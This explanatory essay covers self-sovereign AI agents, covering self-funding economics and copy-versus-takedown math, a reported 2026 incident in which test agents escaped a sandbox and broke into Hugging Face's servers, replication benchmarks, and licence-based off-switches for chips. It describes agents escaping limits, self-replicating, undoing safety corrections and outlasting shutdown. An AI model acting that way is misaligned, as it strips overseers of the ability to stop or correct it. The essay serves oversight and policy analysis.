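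Over the next two or three years, Cotra would also look for better robot hands, rising production of humanoid robots and more general robot software. If the software stagnated, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies build, what they cost and how easily people can repair them. A rapid increase in the number built, even if the robots were mediocre, would suggest to him that he was wrong.

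Cotra and Lee would interpret the spread of specialised machines differently. Cotra sees any automation that takes over more of the chain as a sign of progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee expects factories to use such machines to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire people for the rest and then expand, so a great many people could remain indispensable.

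## AI agents that pay for their own computing

An AI system could stop needing a human sponsor long before it could do without human industry. It would only have to earn enough money to rent computers, as a small internet business does. People would still own the power stations, chip factories and data centres, but whoever started the system could no longer stop it by refusing to pay its bills.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-sovereign if it works without human supervision, earns and spends enough money to keep itself running, can move or copy itself between computers so that no single party can easily shut it down, and changes its methods when conditions change.

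Qu and colleagues assume that a developer gives the agent a goal, such as steady revenue, and that the agent never changes it. The agent doesn't have to be conscious.

### Who can stop it at each level

Qu and colleagues divide the path to self-sovereignty into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and compute that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor or the hosting company, within moments |
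| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn at least what it spends | The hosting company, by switching off the machine or closing the account |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies on other machines and continue there | Hosting companies together, if they remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own methods and code when something stops working | The same companies, but each countermeasure may work only for a while |

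At level 2, savings don't protect the agent, because a host can switch it off however much money the agent has. At level 3, no single company can switch off the agent entirely, although each can still remove the copies on its own machines.

The supplier of the language model can be another control point. An agent that buys its answers from OpenAI or Anthropic stops working when that company closes its account, no matter how many computers hold its other files. To avoid this, the agent needs a model it can run itself, which in practice means a stolen model or an open-weight one that anybody can download. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An agent that relied on an open-weight model would therefore give up some ability.

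Controlling a self-funding AI agent through its money is harder than it looks. The agent would probably keep its funds in a cryptocurrency wallet, which no bank can close and which in effect belongs to whoever has the secret key. But as Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, the companies that issue some digital currencies can freeze them, and websites can refuse to deal with a particular wallet.

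The developer may also want to keep control of the money. If all copies share one wallet with the developer, the developer can stop them from spending by emptying it. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements like this to come first because they let developers collect the profits. They also describe a version in which each copy has a private wallet and pays the developer a kind of tax on its surplus. The developer still makes money but cannot cut off a copy's funds.

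### Breaking even

An agent reaches level 2 when the revenue it can expect over some period at least covers its costs over the same period:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the expected revenue, and $C$ is the total cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

Suppose that a job pays $200 if the client accepts the result and nothing otherwise, and that each attempt costs $20 in all. An agent that succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts breaks even if

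$$200\,s \geq 20, \quad \text{so} \quad s \geq 10 \text{ percent.}$$

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how capable agents are. It measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects, including 3D animation, game development and architectural design, is at least as good as a professional's. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. At the assumed prices, it would have brought in $5 per attempt, for a net loss of $15. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. At that rate, an agent would bring in $82.60 per attempt, for a net gain of $62.60.

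In 13 months, the best score rose from a quarter of the assumed threshold to four times the threshold. Lack of skill was the obvious reason to dismiss the idea of a self-funding agent in 2025, but that reason is much weaker now.

The index measures the quality of finished work, but an agent running a business also has to find clients and persuade them to hire it, possibly on a platform that checks workers' identities. At a score of 41.3 percent, about 59 of every 100 clients would receive work below a professional's standard, and some would demand refunds or get the agent's account closed. The cost per attempt matters as much as the score, and Fable 5.2 reached its score at a high-effort setting, which uses more compute. The same agent would lose money if an attempt cost $90 instead of $20.

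Competition would also push the fee down. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expects agents to bid down the price of ordinary online work until it pays only for their subsistence. If many agents had the same costs and succeeded 41.3 percent of the time, they could underbid one another until the fee reached

$$\frac{20}{0.413} \approx 48 \text{ dollars,}$$

at which point none of them would make a profit. An agent with a weaker open model would already be losing money at that price.

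Even an agent that breaks even on average can go bankrupt through bad luck. One that succeeds exactly 10 percent of the time and starts with $200 can pay for ten attempts. The chance that all ten fail is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35 \text{ percent.}$$

At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the same calculation gives about half a percent. An agent with a success rate well above the threshold therefore earns more and needs a smaller reserve.

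Data on agents' actual earnings are harder to find than test scores. Qu and colleagues cite one builder's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running it continuously for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200 for everything else. They call for tests that measure income and cost together, because a test of skill alone can't show whether an agent would support itself.

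An agent could still cover its costs by doing one narrow kind of work, or by running only when work is available. It could also steal. Ball expects many self-sovereign agents to turn to crime because the margins are better, and an agent running on computers it has broken into pays no rent.

### Outrunning removal

Level 3 has a threshold too. In the notation of Qu and colleagues, a lineage of copies can persist if

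$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}},$$

where the first is the rate at which new working copies start and the second the rate at which people remove them. Mathematicians use a birth-death process to study populations like this. Write $\lambda$ for the rate at which each copy starts another and $\mu$ for the rate at which each copy disappears, and assume that the copies don't affect one another.

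Let $q$ be the chance that a lineage starting from one copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen is either that somebody removes the copy, with probability $\mu/(\lambda+\mu)$, or that it starts a second one. In that case both lineages have to die out, which has probability $q^2$. So

$$q = \frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu} + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\,q^2.$$

The solutions are $q = 1$ and $q = \mu/\lambda$. If copies start no faster than people remove them, the lineage is certain to die out. If they start faster, the chance is $\mu/\lambda$ for one copy and

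$$\left(\frac{\mu}{\lambda}\right)^n$$

for $n$ copies, since every one of the $n$ lineages must fail.

If copies start twice as fast as people remove them, a single copy's lineage dies out half the time, while a lineage that has reached ten copies dies out with probability $1/1024$. Removing the first copy quickly therefore helps far more than removing one copy once there are ten. If copies start only 10 percent faster than they are removed, a single copy's lineage still dies out 91 percent of the time, and a lineage of ten about 39 percent.

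The two thresholds are connected when an agent pays for its own copies. Suppose that each copy has a surplus of $r$ dollars a day and saves it until it can afford the cost $B$ of starting another. New copies then start at a rate of $r/B$ per copy, and the persistence condition becomes

$$\frac{r}{\mu} > B.$$

A copy survives for $1/\mu$ on average, so the lineage grows only if the average copy earns more in its lifetime than its successor costs to start. With a surplus of $50 a day and a starting cost of $500, the lineage shrinks unless copies last more than ten days on average. People can make it shrink by finding copies sooner, making them more expensive to start or reducing what they earn.

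The model's main simplification is to treat copies of the same agent as independent. They may share a wallet, a hosting company or a flaw, so one event could remove them all, as one solar flare could have damaged every copy of Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's file system. If the chance of such an event is 5 percent, ten copies die out about 5 percent of the time, not the one time in a thousand calculated by assuming independence. Growth would also slow as copies competed for the same jobs and processors, and removal would probably speed up once companies knew what to look for. An agent at level 4 could change its behaviour in response, so neither rate would stay fixed.

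Other omitted factors help the agent survive. A lineage with no running copies may still exist as files on a disk, or as an agent that has run out of money. Hu and Fangting note that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent on a blockchain (a public ledger kept by thousands of computers) by adding funds to its wallet. People can also release a new agent after the last one has gone. Ball has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release self-sovereign agents.

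### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have had no direct internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model trained to be very persistent, and some to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

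The agents got onto the internet on 8 July. They suspected that Hugging Face held answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They shared passwords and methods through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents could read 956 secrets, such as passwords, stored on OpenAI's systems.

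Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models only on 20 July, 12 days after they had reached the internet. A monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop it.

These agents met part of the definition of self-sovereignty, because they worked for days without anyone's approval and adapted when something blocked them. But OpenAI paid for their computing, and Ball writes that their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines. The code they ran at Hugging Face gave them a foothold there, while the models directing it still ran at OpenAI, where someone could have unplugged the machines as a last resort.

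The agents apparently had no aim of surviving on their own. OpenAI (2026) described them in its first statement as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Ball points out that they did not look for replacement compute, which an agent trying to outlast a shutdown would have done. This is good evidence that an agent can escape its limits without trying to become independent, but weaker evidence about whether these agents could have become independent, because they had no reason to try.

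The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* (2026) argues that OpenAI should have to show after every such escape that no copy is running elsewhere, although its author thinks a copy is unlikely. That seems reasonable. A model's size would help investigators, since large models are hard to move unnoticed. The biggest file OpenAI reports the agents downloading from a Hugging Face user's account was 731 megabytes, while the largest Llama 3 model is 810 gigabytes, about 1,100 times that size.

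In September, OpenAI still called this the most severe activity of its kind that it had found from its models (*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*).

### Tests of copying and experiments with money

AISI built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks, to measure whether models could replicate on their own. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, copying them onto other computers, and staying there. AISI first ran RepliBench on five models in 2025 and found no credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent cloud computers but had trouble with the identity checks that financial companies require.

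According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on a selection of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were better at obtaining money and compute than at installing a copy of themselves and keeping it running. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate without being prompted to.

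A high score on separate tasks can hide a low chance of completing them all. If replication took four steps and a model succeeded at each 60 percent of the time, independently, it would complete all four

$$0.6^4 \approx 13 \text{ percent}$$

of the time. AISI used simulated versions of outside services where it could, so real companies' defences might lower this further. It designed the tests mainly to show inability, on the reasoning that a model that fails the parts probably can't do the whole.

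By 26 October 2026 AISI had announced no newer replication scores on its blog, though its updates that year covered related abilities. In March it introduced a test of whether agents can break out of the sealed environments researchers run them in. In May it reported that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded the trend.

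*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes an open-weight model that broke into a test machine and installed a working copy of itself there. The copy then did the same to the next machine, in a chain of three steps. Closed models took the same test but copied an open model's weights instead of their own. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the older Opus 4.

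The best open model in these tests copied itself in 33 percent of attempts, and a larger one did so in 19 percent. Even at 19 percent, copies could sustain a lineage if each made more than five attempts on average before somebody removed it. However, these rates come from machines that researchers set up, and nobody was trying to remove the copies, as the owners of real machines would.

Live experiments with money have run since 2024, when the Spore.fun project launched. According to Hu and Fangting, its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to pay for their computing, and produce successor agents. A study of the project found that some lineages survived and others died out under market pressure. Agents found ways to exploit the platform's rules, and descendants came to behave differently from one another.

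Spore.fun shows that people will release such agents and that the agents can run for a time on the money they raise, but it is poor evidence that they could pay for their computing by working. Qu and colleagues observe that most projects of this kind rely on a single source of income, usually tokens that speculators buy for amusement. If a platform changes its rules or the tokens go out of fashion, all the agents lose their income at the same time.

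### A copy that nobody can correct

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers can replace the model for every customer. It has no equivalent of Voyager's uplink for a copy on somebody else's computer, so it can publish a correction but cannot make the copy install it. Whoever runs the copy can also remove its built-in safeguards, which AISI says is quick and cheap to do with open models.

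A level 4 agent would make this worse, because it would choose its own updates. In the cycle Qu and colleagues describe, the agent proposes a change, tests it, installs it, watches the results and undoes it if performance falls. If the agent measured performance by profit and a correction made it refuse lucrative but harmful work, it would treat the correction as a failed update and undo it.

The person who launched the agent may be locked out too. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't inspect. An agent can create its secret key there, so nobody else can give orders in its name. People would then lose three of the four abilities that Voyager's engineers have: seeing the agent's internal state, giving it orders and changing its program. They could still end its operation by switching off the computer, if they knew which one it was running on.

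Counting copies is difficult even inside one company. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all its work with the family of research models behind the Hugging Face attack and locked away the weights. Six days later it found and shut down another version still in light use.

### When the owner dies

Voyager's backup mission load lets it keep working if its operators can no longer reach it. An agent on a blockchain would keep working by default. Hu and Fangting consider what happens when its owner dies, loses the key, or belongs to an organisation whose members have stopped taking part. The agent continues to trade and pay its bills, and the ledger doesn't show that anyone has gone. Nobody notices if its behaviour drifts, because only the owner was watching it. Hu and Fangting compare such agents to feral animals, which keep the abilities people bred into them but no longer have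 an owner responsible for the damage they do.

To explore a remedy, they invented a technical standard dated 2035, under which every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. They then looked for ways to cheat it, with these results:

1. The system needs proof that an owner has died. Thieves forge it to take over agents whose owners are alive, or suppress it so that a dead person's agents keep paying the wrong people. The rule even gives heirs a reason for murder.
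2. The designers add witnesses, waiting periods and stricter identity checks. These work, but they also make a verified human identity more valuable to fake.
3. An agent hires people to pass the checks on its behalf, sets up a fictitious human heir and inherits itself. Its paperwork is in perfect order.

This is a thought experiment, and real courts could investigate a suspicious heir in ways an automatic registry can't. But it shows that a rule requiring a human owner is only as effective as the check that the owner exists.

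### Admit them or prohibit them

Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable because the abilities that would make an agent independent are largely the ones customers want, no country can impose its safety methods on every developer, and some people will release such agents on purpose. Ball doesn't welcome this but thinks the law should prepare for it by making agents identifiable.

Under Ball's proposal, each agent would have a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. Most identifiers would trace back to a responsible human user. Agents without one could trade as long as they obeyed the law, though they might be unable to buy houses or operate bulldozers. If such an agent committed crimes, companies would refuse to deal with it and the authorities would freeze its assets. People could still post anonymously, but renting large amounts of compute would require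 identification.

Ball mainly objects that a complete ban would bar every such agent from lawful work and leave crime as the only way to earn. Ball compares this to the war on drugs, in which prohibition made the trade more violent. Qu and colleagues also doubt that central control could keep such agents from existing, since they can spread across companies and countries, but expect it to affect how common the agents are.

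That may be enough for supporters of a ban. The persistence condition gives them a good answer to the objection that a ban would be futile, because a lineage below the threshold dies out even if nobody finds every copy. A law that forbade hosting and payment companies to serve agents without a human sponsor would reduce each copy's income, shorten its life and raise the cost of starting another. Some agents would survive by stealing compute, and Qu and colleagues warn that a few agents can do great harm, as early malware did. But allowing agents to earn money lawfully wouldn't stop them from committing crimes as well, and the money would pay for more copies.

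Ball's own forecast is a problem for the proposal to admit them. The threat of exclusion from lawful work deters an agent only if that work is worth something to it. If competition reduces the pay to subsistence, an agent that can earn more from crime has little to lose. Ball could reply that freezing an agent's assets would still hurt it, and that a record of good conduct might give it access to better-paid work. Whether this would be enough to deter crime depends on prices nobody knows yet.

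A third position is to let agents work but require each one to have a human sponsor who is legally responsible for it. This is closest to present law, which holds developers, deployers or operators liable. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability suit to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. A liable sponsor has a reason to keep an off switch that works. But a sponsor can be anonymous, bankrupt or dead, and after an agent has been changed and copied for years, a court may struggle to connect the harm with anything the sponsor did.

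To cover that gap, Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could treat the agent as a limited legal entity that could be sued, fined and required to carry insurance or post a bond. The people who enable the agent or profit from it would remain liable. They reject full legal personhood because developers could release a harmful agent and shift the blame to it. A bond is useful when the sponsor disappears because somebody else already holds the money.

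Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, goes much further than Ball and wants agents to be economic equals of humans. Agents would issue their own identities and earn trust through a public record of their work. This would be quick and need no government, but an agent with a bad record could create a new identity. Its only penalty would be starting again without a reputation, which may not deter an agent that can start a hundred copies of itself.

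All the other proposals need a stricter check. To enforce a ban, a sponsorship rule or a blacklist, a hosting company must be able to tell whether a real and responsible person is behind an account. Ball writes that nobody is close to building a system that can do this. Ball expects a project led by the US government to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes, and suggests that a company or charity that doesn't exist yet may have to build the system.

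## Dependence built in on purpose

A hosting company that checks its customers can turn an agent away, but it can't keep the agent off computers it doesn't own. Engineers could instead build a dependence into the machine, so that it stops unless somebody keeps supplying something few people have. A treaty requires something like this of certain landmines, biologists have done it with bacteria, and researchers have proposed it for AI chips.

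A deliberately built-in dependence might replace a natural one that a machine has lost, such as the need for resupply. How well it would work depends on what people withhold, how soon withholding it affects the machine, how often the mechanism fails, and who can remove it.

### Mines that run out of battery

A simple pressure mine needs neither power nor orders, so it can kill someone long after the army that laid it has left. An army that scatters mines from aircraft or with artillery may not know exactly where they landed.

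*Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby traps, forbids armies from scattering anti-personnel mines in this way unless each mine has two mechanisms. One blows up the mine after a set time. The other is self-deactivation, which the treaty defines as the "irreversible exhaustion of a component, for example, a battery", that the mine needs in order to work.

At most 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. After 120 days, at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the battery has to disable 99 percent of the mines that the first mechanism missed:

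$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001.$$

Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain unexploded after a month, and up to ten could still work after four months.

A battery is a good backup for a mine's self-destruct mechanism because it runs down by itself. Self-destruction requires a working clock, circuit and detonator, but the mine will deactivate once its battery loses its charge, even if the clock has broken. Nothing recharges the battery, so designers avoid the difficulty of passivating a satellite that has solar panels.

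However, the battery's life is fixed at the factory, so nobody can use it to end a minefield early. If a war ends on the tenth day, the mines can stay dangerous for weeks. They still contain explosive after the battery dies, and people clearing the field may not be able to tell a dead mine from a live one. The treaty therefore keeps the parties responsible for clearing their mines. Some mines have an anti-handling device, which goes off when somebody tampers with the mine. The treaty forbids fitting one to a self-deactivating mine if the device could still work after the mine has deactivated.

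For mines laid by hand, the treaty allows guards in place of the mechanisms. The mines must lie in a marked, fenced area that soldiers watch, and the army must clear them before it leaves. If an enemy attack drives the army out and it can't meet these conditions, the treaty excuses it until it regains control of the area. Until then, the enemy must protect the area as far as it can. Like the FCC's exceptions for broken satellites, this one applies when the system is most likely to be out of anyone's control.

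Governments could delay the new rules by up to nine years for mines made before the treaty took effect. Belarus invoked this clause in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

The percentages apply to a mine's design and construction, and its performance in mud or frost may be worse. Even on a test range, the stricter limit is hard to confirm. If one mine in 1,000 still works when it shouldn't, the chance of finding none among $n$ test mines is

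$$0.999^n,$$

which falls to 5 percent only at about 3,000 mines. A manufacturer that tested 300 without a failure could rule out only rates above about one in 100.

### Bacteria that need a synthetic nutrient

A faulty mine remains a single mine, but a bacterium that no longer needs its supply can multiply.

Biologists have made bacteria depend on a supplied nutrient since the early days of gene cloning. *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety* describes χ1776, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that lacked the genes to make two substances it needed, so people had to add them to its food. This dependence gives only weak control because other organisms make the same substances, and an escaped cell might find them outside the laboratory.

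A nutrient that doesn't occur in nature has no such substitute. Cells build proteins from amino acids, and a gene specifies each amino acid with a codon, a group of three DNA letters. The codon TAG normally marks the end of a protein. In a 2015 *Nature* paper, Rovner and colleagues described *E. coli* strains that read TAG as a synthetic amino acid. They inserted the codon into several genes the cell can't live without, according to the review *Genetic Code Expansion*. Without the synthetic amino acid, the cell can't make those proteins properly and stops growing.

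Mandell and colleagues published a related design in *Nature* that year. They put the codon into essential genes that they had first redesigned by computer, a method that *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* also mentions. An ordinary amino acid would presumably not fit in the redesigned proteins.

One of Rovner's strains needed the synthetic amino acid in three essential genes at once, and its escape rate was too low to detect. If a cell had a one-in-a-million chance of losing the dependence in any one gene, and the three losses were independent, its chance of losing all three would be one in $10^{18}$. But a single mutation in the machinery that reads codons could make the cell put an ordinary amino acid at every TAG codon, which would remove the dependence in all three genes at once. The team deleted some of the genes for that machinery, probably to prevent this.

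An undetectable rate isn't zero. As with the mines, a test of $N$ cells without an escape rules out only rates above about $3/N$. Even at one escape in a trillion, a population of 100 trillion cells would produce

$$10^{14} \times 10^{-12} = 100$$

escapes. A dense culture holds about a billion cells per millilitre, so 100 trillion would fit in 100 litres. With enough food, a single escaped cell could grow back to 100 trillion in 47 doublings. A laboratory strain may compete badly in the wild, but a hundred cells have more chances than one.

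Other designs have much higher measured rates. The table converts each rate into the number of escapes expected among 100 trillion cells.

| Design | Escape rate | Escapes among 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* with a toxin, and an antidote that needs a synthetic amino acid | 14 in a million cell divisions | About 1.4 billion |
| *E. coli* that needs theophylline, a drug (18 strains) | 1.8 to 29 in a million cells | 180 million to 2.9 billion |
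| *Bacillus subtilis* that needs a synthetic amino acid | Under 3.67 in 10 billion cells | Fewer than 36,700 |

The figures come from *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid*, *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* and *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis*, in that order. Most of the theophylline measurements were at the test's detection limit, so the true rates may be lower. The US National Institutes of Health recommends at most one escape per 100 million cells, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*. Of the three designs, only the *Bacillus* strains clearly meet this limit.

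The toxin design probably does badly because a mutation that disables the toxin also removes the need for the antidote, and the cell loses nothing it uses. In Rovner's design, a cell that loses one of the altered genes dies. A dependence is therefore harder to remove if it is built into a part that the organism needs anyway.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

An AI chip needs electricity, but a thief can plug it in anywhere. An expiring licence is a permission to run that lapses unless an authority renews it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, described a version that manufacturers might add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the software built into a device. It builds on more general proposals by Aarne, Kulp and their colleagues, and works like this:

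1. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and is not older than a minimum version.
2. The owner sends the chip's permanent identity number to a regulator and asks for a licence.
3. If the regulator agrees, it signs a small file containing the identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the chip's basic steps.
4. The chip checks the signature and the identity number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so that nobody can use a licence twice.
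5. It records the licence number, adds the allowance to a counter and starts work.
6. The counter falls with each cycle. At zero, the chip looks for another licence and refuses to compute until it has one.

The regulator signs with a private key, and the chip needs only the matching public key to check the signature. The chip therefore holds no secret that would let a thief forge the regulator's signature, unlike a spacecraft that authenticates commands with a shared key.

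Petrie's sample licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, which is about right for a large AI chip, it would last

$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.7 \times 10^{9}} \approx 588{,}000 \text{ seconds,}$$

or 6.8 days. If a regulator stops renewing a licence of length $L$, the chip can run for at most $L$ longer, and for half of $L$ on average if the refusal comes at a random moment. An owner who has saved $k$ unused licences can run it for up to $(k+1)L$. These licences count cycles instead of dates, so a saved one would still work a year later. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more.

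Voyager keeps working after its command-loss timer runs out, but a chip stops when its licence expires, whatever the reason no renewal arrived. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) argues that the chip has to stop on its own because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

Choosing $L$ has the same trade-off as setting a command-loss timer, since a short licence makes an ordinary outage more likely to stop the chip by mistake. Petrie suggests a period of days. That is far slower than OpenAI's 35-second stop, so a licence makes more sense as a backstop for chips that an operator can no longer reach.

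### Making the licence hard to remove

A firmware check is fairly easy to build, but a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might bypass it at a single point. In Petrie's 2025 design, each chip contains thousands of small security blocks that check licences independently. Each block sends out a random number to request a licence, and the licence works only with that number. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. Both features make it hard to stockpile licences.

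Each block performs a small, necessary part of the chip's work, such as sending data left or right. An attacker who removes a block also damages the chip, much as a cell dies if it loses one of Rovner's altered genes. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks. Suppose that this takes 5,000 separate edits and that each succeeds without damage 99.9 percent of the time. The chance that all of them succeed is

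$$0.999^{5000} \approx 0.7 \text{ percent.}$$

The calculation covers only attacks on one block at a time. A mistake in the shared design could open every block at once, so Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block in each chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing the chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. Tampering with the enclosure would wipe the secret keys inside and could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but notes that it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down.

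An expired licence could also slow the chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and would disrupt other programs on the same system. Slowing the chip would also reduce the damage if a licence expired by mistake, but an AI that did harm slowly could continue.

These designs are a long way from use. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that developers demonstrated an early prototype of the enclosure design in November 2024. In April 2026, Ansari judged that on-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations, still needed research and had no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take four more years for enough of the chips to be in use. In 2024, Petrie thought the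 simpler firmware version could be ready within a year.

The designed dependencies compare as follows:

| | Scattered mines | Bacteria | Licensed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people withhold | Nothing at the time; the designer limits the battery | A synthetic amino acid | The next licence |
| How soon it works | 30 days for most, 120 for nearly all | When the cells have used up what they have | By the end of the current licence |
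| How often it fails | At most 1 in 1,000 by design | From about 1 in 70,000 to too rarely to detect | Unknown |
| Who or what can remove it | The manufacturer, before the army lays the mine | Chance mutations | Owners, thieves and governments with the right tools or keys |

A licence is more precise than most of the physical control points, because a regulator can refuse it to one chip and renew it for the next. But it also has the most capable opponents, because they can work against it deliberately, which a mutation can't. People who want unlicensed computing can study the design, and an AI running on the chips might have its own reasons to remove the limit.

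### What Congress may require

Congress is considering a weaker measure that would track exported chips but could not disable them. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to make regulators track chips and to keep improperly licensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsored in May 2025, focuses on tracking.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Under the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips within a year of the law taking effect, to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software or hardware,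 but periodic inspections of the buyer's site would also count.

Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand, and that the deadlines are too long. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, and it could decide not to require any.

A chip can also show its location by answering a signal. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the answer takes limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the distance is at most

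$$300{,}000 \times \frac{0.010}{2} = 1{,}500 \text{ kilometres.}$$

A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the answer arrive early. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine closer to the server.

People disagree about whether chipmakers can meet the tracking requirements. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the requirements, but had put nothing in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. That is better evidence that a basic location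 check is feasible than that one could withstand skilled smugglers.

On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. The other two bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking machines. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package.

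Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Scott's committee on the day of the agreement that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for government audits.

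Tracking could help officials find the right building in an emergency, if somebody keeps the records. Rehman notes that the bill allows the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported chip but doesn't require it to. To stop a diverted chip, officials would still have to reach it or persuade whoever controls its power supply to cut the power.

### Stopping the wrong chips

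An expired licence could stop a hospital's chips as well as a smuggler's. This would happen if a cut cable, a fault at the regulator or a dispute over paperwork blocked renewal until the licence ran out. Petrie would allow days to restore contact and prepare other routes, including satellite links and licences carried by hand on storage devices. Regulators could also give vital services longer licences, but those chips would then be the most useful to steal.

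The signing key creates a larger risk of the same kind. Destroying every copy would eventually stop all the chips that depend on it for good, and anyone who stole a copy could issue themselves unlimited licences. Keeping more copies protects against loss but makes theft easier. Petrie proposes dividing the power to sign among several parties and requiring some of them to cooperate.

Suppose that three parties hold separate keys and any two can approve a licence. If each key has a chance $p$ of being stolen in a given year, independently, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

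$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

With $p$ at 1 percent, this is about 0.03 percent. The same formula gives the chance of losing two keys, which would stop renewals, so the arrangement reduces the danger from both theft and loss. Requiring all three signatures would make a successful theft even less likely, but then losing any one key would stop every chip.

Whoever controls renewal could also use it against a competitor, a political opponent or another country. Sharing the keys reduces this risk only if the holders are independent, which three agencies of one government would not be. Petrie's 2024 proposal would keep the decision away from chipmakers, because they have a commercial interest in approving licences, but leaves open who should make it. Countries could share the keys under a treaty, but each would have to accept that the others might together switch off its chips.

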